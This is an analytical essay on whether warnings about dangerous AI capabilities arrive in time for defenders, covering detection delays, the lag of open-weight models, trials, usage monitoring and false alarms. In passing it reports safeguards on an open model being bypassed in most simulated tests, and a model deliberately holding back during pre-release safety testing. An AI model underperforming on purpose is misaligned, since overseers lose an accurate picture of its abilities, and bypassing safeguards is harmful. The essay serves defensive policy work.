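A warning about a dangerous AI capability is useful only if defenders can act on it before attackers can use the capability. Somebody has to detect the capability, and defenders then have to respond, so the warning comes in time if:

detection delay + response delay < time until harmful actors can use the capability

Suppose a company releases a closed model that can break into water utilities, and an open-weight model with the same ability appears five months later. If a test reveals the ability after one month and the utilities need three months to protect themselves, they finish a month before the open-weight model appears. If the test reveals it only after three months, they finish a month too late. The later warning still has some value, because a utility that needs only two months would be ready in time.

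### How much time each measurement uses up

The table applies the rule to the measurements in earlier sections, on the assumption that each measurement starts the day a closed model comes out and that an open-weight model catches up four months later.

| Measurement | Detection delay | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test before release | None, if the developer reports the result at once | Four months or more |
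| Incident report under a state law | 3 to 15 days | At least three and a half months |
| Usage index | 40 days to two months | Two to two and a half months |
| Census supplement on AI | Several months | Little or none |
| Wet-lab trial of beginners | Two months for the trial, about six more until publication | None (four months late) |

The faster measurements have drawbacks. A usage index appears months before a trial's results but cannot measure uplift. A developer files an incident report within days, but only after something has gone wrong, and only officials see it. The wet-lab trial is the slowest measurement in the table but the only one that shows whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work.

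Much of the delay comes from analysis and publication, which governments could shorten. The Census Bureau publishes its regular AI figures 18 days after the period they cover. Researchers running a trial could also brief officials as soon as they know the main result and publish the full paper later.

### How far open-weight models trail

The time until attackers can use a capability is harder to measure. Researchers usually estimate it from the lag between a closed model and the first open-weight model that performs equally well.

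| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General | Average of the best models, early 2026 | 4 months |
| General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 months |
| General | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | Almost 6 months |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month average comes from Epoch AI. The figures for Kimi and Ergo come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measures the time from the release of the first public closed model with the same score to each model's release. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 lagged by six months in general ability but only four in hacking. The British estimate of four to seven months, which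 also covers DeepSeek V4-Pro, comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The figure for GLM-5.3 comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Open models' lag in hacking seems to have shortened. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. But it warns against using the newer figure to predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

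A single figure for the lag also hides differences between abilities, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks but almost seven months behind on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. A hospital might therefore have more time to prepare for a complete takeover than for an attacker who needs help with a single step.

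Defenders should plan for the shortest plausible lag, not the average. If lags range from two to seven months and average more than four, a defence that takes four months will still be late for some models. The lag should also be counted to the day the open model came out. Raschka put Kimi's lag at 64 days on its release, which was all the time defenders had, and at 93 days a month later, because no better open model had appeared in the meantime.

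Even a correctly measured lag is only a rough guide to when attackers can use a capability. They may use it sooner by bypassing a closed model's safeguards or buying resold access, or later if they lack the skill or equipment. Raschka notes that closed models may also have reached the same level privately before their release. That gives defenders extra time only if the company tells them.

### The adaptation buffer

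Toner calls this interval the adaptation buffer. The idea depends on the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falling quickly, even as the cost of building the most advanced model keeps rising. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government might be able to track the few companies at the frontier, but it cannot keep a fixed level of ability out of attackers' hands for long.

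Toner suggests that companies could lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a dangerous capability, and researchers could lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier. Defenders could use the time to train the staff of power and water companies, build new AI models into security software, and plan how to recover from a major attack. Against biological attacks, they could stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses.

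In one real case, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Its authors work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the US government also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking.

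The buffer for this kind of ability therefore lasted four to five months. GLM-5.3 may still be worse at hacking than Mythos Preview. If Barry's figure of six to seven months is counted back from GLM-5.3's August release, the model matched the best closed models of January or February. During the buffer, the organisations in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, although attackers that autumn mostly exploited flaws that were already known.

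For biology, people disagree about whether the buffer has started. Toner thought it had begun when OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping beginners create known biological threats. The buffer is already over if judged by written tests, on which open models such as Beam outscore virologists. But Active Site's trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit for beginners in the laboratory, which suggests that the buffer may have begun later than Toner thought. A government that relied on the written tests would have started preparing much sooner than one that waited for the trial.

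Toner does not claim that the strategy will always work. Several new threats might arrive at once, or power companies might find their security too hard to overhaul. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no buffer, because attackers would already have those models.

### A trial every six months

If researchers ran a laboratory trial every six months, as the post for METR proposed, and models came out at random dates, the next trial would start an average of three months after a model's release. With trials starting on January 1 and July 1, the gap would be almost six months for a model released on January 2 and one day for a model released on June 30.

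The laboratory sessions take about two months. If analysis and publication take six months, as they did for the first trial, the results appear at least eight months after a model's release, and 11 months after it on average. The longest estimate of the open-weight lag is seven months, so attackers would probably have an equally capable open model before anybody read the results.

If the team published after one month instead, the average delay would fall to six months, with a range from three to nine. With a four-month lag, the results would come out before the open model only for models released in the month before a trial, about one in six. With a seven-month lag, they would come out first for two thirds of models. Defenders would still need time to respond after the results came out.

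Holding trials every three months would shorten the average wait by only six weeks. The post for METR also mentions a "continuous" trial, in which new participants join as new models appear. That would remove the wait, but fewer people would use each model, and the first trial was already too small to detect a doubling of the success rate.

Trials can still help give early warning if they show which scores on quick tests correspond to real success in the laboratory. If a developer's next model reaches such a score, the developer can warn people before releasing it, provided the last trial is recent enough for the relationship to hold.

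### One conversation in ten million

Usage indices are faster but can miss rare misuse completely. Suppose that one conversation in ten million involves an attempt to make a biological weapon, and that a company draws a random sample of one million. The chance that at least one such conversation appears in the sample is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

The sample therefore has about a 10% chance of containing any misuse of this kind. Even if it did, an index like Anthropic's January edition would not show the misuse, because that edition left out groups of fewer than 15 conversations. The company would need a sample of about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one case, and 150 million to expect 15 cases.

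For misuse of an open-weight model on somebody's own computer, the chance is zero, however large the sample.

A company can do better on its own service by having software check every conversation. If the service handles a billion conversations a month, about 100 will involve this misuse. Suppose the software catches all 100 but also wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 100,000. Staff would have to review about 10,100 conversations to find the 100 real cases, which is a lot of work but possible. Anthropic found the 2025 spying campaign through its threat intelligence team, not its economic index. But this kind of monitoring detects misuse only after somebody has tried it.

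### The cryptography warning of December 2026

A capability can also exist for months before anyone outside a company uses it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models.

This warning came from capability tests before release. Usage indices and surveys could not have provided it, because the public did not have the models. An uplift trial would have been unnecessary, because finding the weaknesses already proved the ability. The reporting rules in American state laws probably did not apply either, because the tests had not hurt anyone and there was no sign that the models had deceived their developers. The companies chose to look for this ability and then told the US government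 what they found.

Defenders could respond quickly because the US standards agency NIST had already published new encryption standards to protect against future quantum computers. According to the companies, these standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Officials could therefore tell people how to protect themselves without revealing which methods were weak or how to attack them.

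The response will still take months. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to the new standards over several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. Most organisations know less about the danger and have fewer specialists. Switching to the new standards will not protect any encrypted messages that attackers copy now and learn to decrypt later.

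Outsiders can't tell whether the warning came early enough. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, which makes sense for security but prevents anyone else from calculating the detection delay. Nobody knows when another developer will find the same weaknesses, either. The companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. A foreign laboratory that found the weaknesses first might have told nobody.

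The announcement also showed how hard it is to warn people without alarming them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of confusing messages. On Monday, Anthropic disclosed a different, theoretical attack on encryption designed for the quantum era. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) called for the switch to new encryption to speed up immediately. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin plunged, and cybersecurity shares soared.

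Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that security experts had found no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption, but still advised businesses to switch quickly. That advice would have been a better first message. The companies and the government did not issue coordinated statements until Saturday. They had consulted closely on what to disclose and when, but apparently had not prepared a clear answer to the obvious question of whether people's bank accounts were safe.

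Pre-release tests can miss an ability that nobody thought to test for, and a model may hold back during the test, as GPT-6 Astra did on safety research. A company might also prefer to keep an embarrassing or valuable discovery secret. A government could reduce this secrecy by requiring developers to report such discoveries within a fixed time. It could also keep a confidential record of when each company found an ability, when the company reported it to officials and when defences were in place, so that independent reviewers could later check whether the warning was fast enough.

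### Three ways to deal with the evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities advance quickly but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may lock in policies that do not work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

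A company can respond faster if it agrees in advance which result will trigger which action, or builds safeguards before anyone knows they are needed. Suppose an open model will catch up in five months, and a company takes two months to detect a dangerous ability, two to argue about what the result means, and four to build and install a safeguard. Those steps take eight months in total, so the safeguard would arrive three months after the open model catches up.

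| Preparation | Total time | Ready within five months? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | No, three months late |
| Agreed trigger, so no argument | 6 months | No, one month late |
| Safeguard already built, installed in one month | 5 months | Only just |
| Both | 3 months | Yes, two months early |

The "if-then commitments" that the Carnegie Endowment described in 2024 are based on agreed triggers. A statement carried by the news agency AAP lists these commitments among the practical approaches in the *International AI Safety Report*, but adds that risk management is still immature and has few quantitative benchmarks. Anthropic has run into two of the difficulties with triggers. It changed a biology threshold between models, and its threshold for faster AI research was too precise for the available measurements.

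A company could allow for imprecise measurements by committing to act when the upper end of the estimated range passes the threshold. It should also name the person who has to act and publicly explain any change to a threshold.

The post for METR suggests separate triggers for starting work on a safeguard and for requiring it to work reliably, with the first coming much earlier. If a company begins using a filter before it is essential, attackers and customers will expose its faults, and engineers can make it block fewer legitimate scientific questions. But some of the work will be wasted if the danger never appears.

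The third answer is to build resilience, which can begin before any warning. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this "societal adaptation", meaning reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. Kapoor and Narayanan propose, for example, that governments track access to dangerous biological materials and ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds, to find gaps in the controls before an attacker does.

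Resilience still depends on speed, particularly in computer security, because a published software fix reveals information about the flaw it repairs. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could use fixes Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser to build working attacks before users had received the fixes. Publishing a fix can therefore give attackers a head start unless the update reaches users almost immediately.

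### What false alarms cost

Casper and colleagues warn that demands for evidence can delay action. The sceptics' best reply is that acting on a false alarm can also do lasting damage. Kapoor and Narayanan give encryption as an example. In the 1990s, the US government feared that encryption would help criminals hide their communications. It restricted exports, proposed that it should always have a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later governments removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

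The fear had some basis, since criminals do use encryption. But strict and lasting controls would have made everyone else less secure. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that restrictions on AI would likewise cut off many legitimate users to stop a few attackers, and that governments would keep the new powers and extend them to later technologies.

False alarms are likely to be common even if the tests are good. Suppose one model in 50 has a dangerous ability, and a test detects it 90% of the time but also raises an alarm for 10% of safe models. Among 500 models, the test would catch nine of the ten dangerous ones and raise false alarms for 49 of the 490 safe ones. Only nine of the 58 alarms, or about 16%, would be real.

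If every alarm led to a ban, governments would ban about five safe models for each dangerous one. But if the first alarm led only to a confidential notice and a second, independent test of the same quality, about eight dangerous models and five safe ones would fail both tests, so more than 60% of the confirmed alarms would be real. The second test takes time, so a company should start preparing safeguards after the first alarm but avoid drastic steps until the second test confirms it.

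The harm from a false alarm therefore depends mainly on how people respond to it. If the December warning turns out to have been exaggerated, organisations will have switched earlier than necessary to encryption that they needed anyway. A mistaken ban on open-weight models would do far more harm. Sceptics are right to ask for stronger evidence before severe restrictions are imposed, but weaker evidence can justify precautions that do little harm and are easy to reverse.

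Repeated false alarms can also make organisations less responsive to warnings. A hospital that cancels appointments to install an urgent fix, and then hears that nobody used the flaw, may act more slowly the next time. A public record of past warnings, including those that proved wrong, would help organisations decide how seriously to take a new one.

### Harms that build up and harms that arrive at once

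How much evidence to wait for also depends on how the harm unfolds. Suppose that losses from a new type of fraud rise evenly from nothing to $100 million a month over two years, for a total of $1.2 billion. If officials take six months to notice the trend and another six to stop the fraud, victims lose $300 million, so acting on even this late warning prevents three quarters of the losses.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to observe AI in use. This works well for harms where evidence from the first cases can be used to protect other people, and where governments can correct a policy that turns out badly. Most fraud, many cyberattacks and the loss of jobs to automation are harms of this kind.

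A record of past incidents gives poor warning if the first incident is the catastrophe. A record of AI-assisted pandemics would be empty until the first one, which might kill millions of people. The absence of cases is also weak evidence that the risk is small. Even if the chance of such an attack were 25% every year, there would be about a 6% chance of ten years without one. Ten years without an attack would therefore rule out only very high risks, but even a risk of 1% a year would be unacceptable.

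Warning of such an event has to come from earlier, less certain signs, such as capability tests, laboratory trials, failed attempts and suspicious orders for DNA. Because a missed warning could do much more harm here than for fraud, it makes sense to accept more false alarms, provided that most alarms lead to precautions that governments can reverse.

Some harms fall between the two. Harm from cyberattacks usually accumulates, but a single attack could shut down a power grid. A pandemic may begin with one release but takes weeks to spread, so disease monitoring and stockpiled masks could still save many lives even if every earlier warning had failed. Toner is more confident that people can adapt to misuse of AI than to AI systems that escape human control. People have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.
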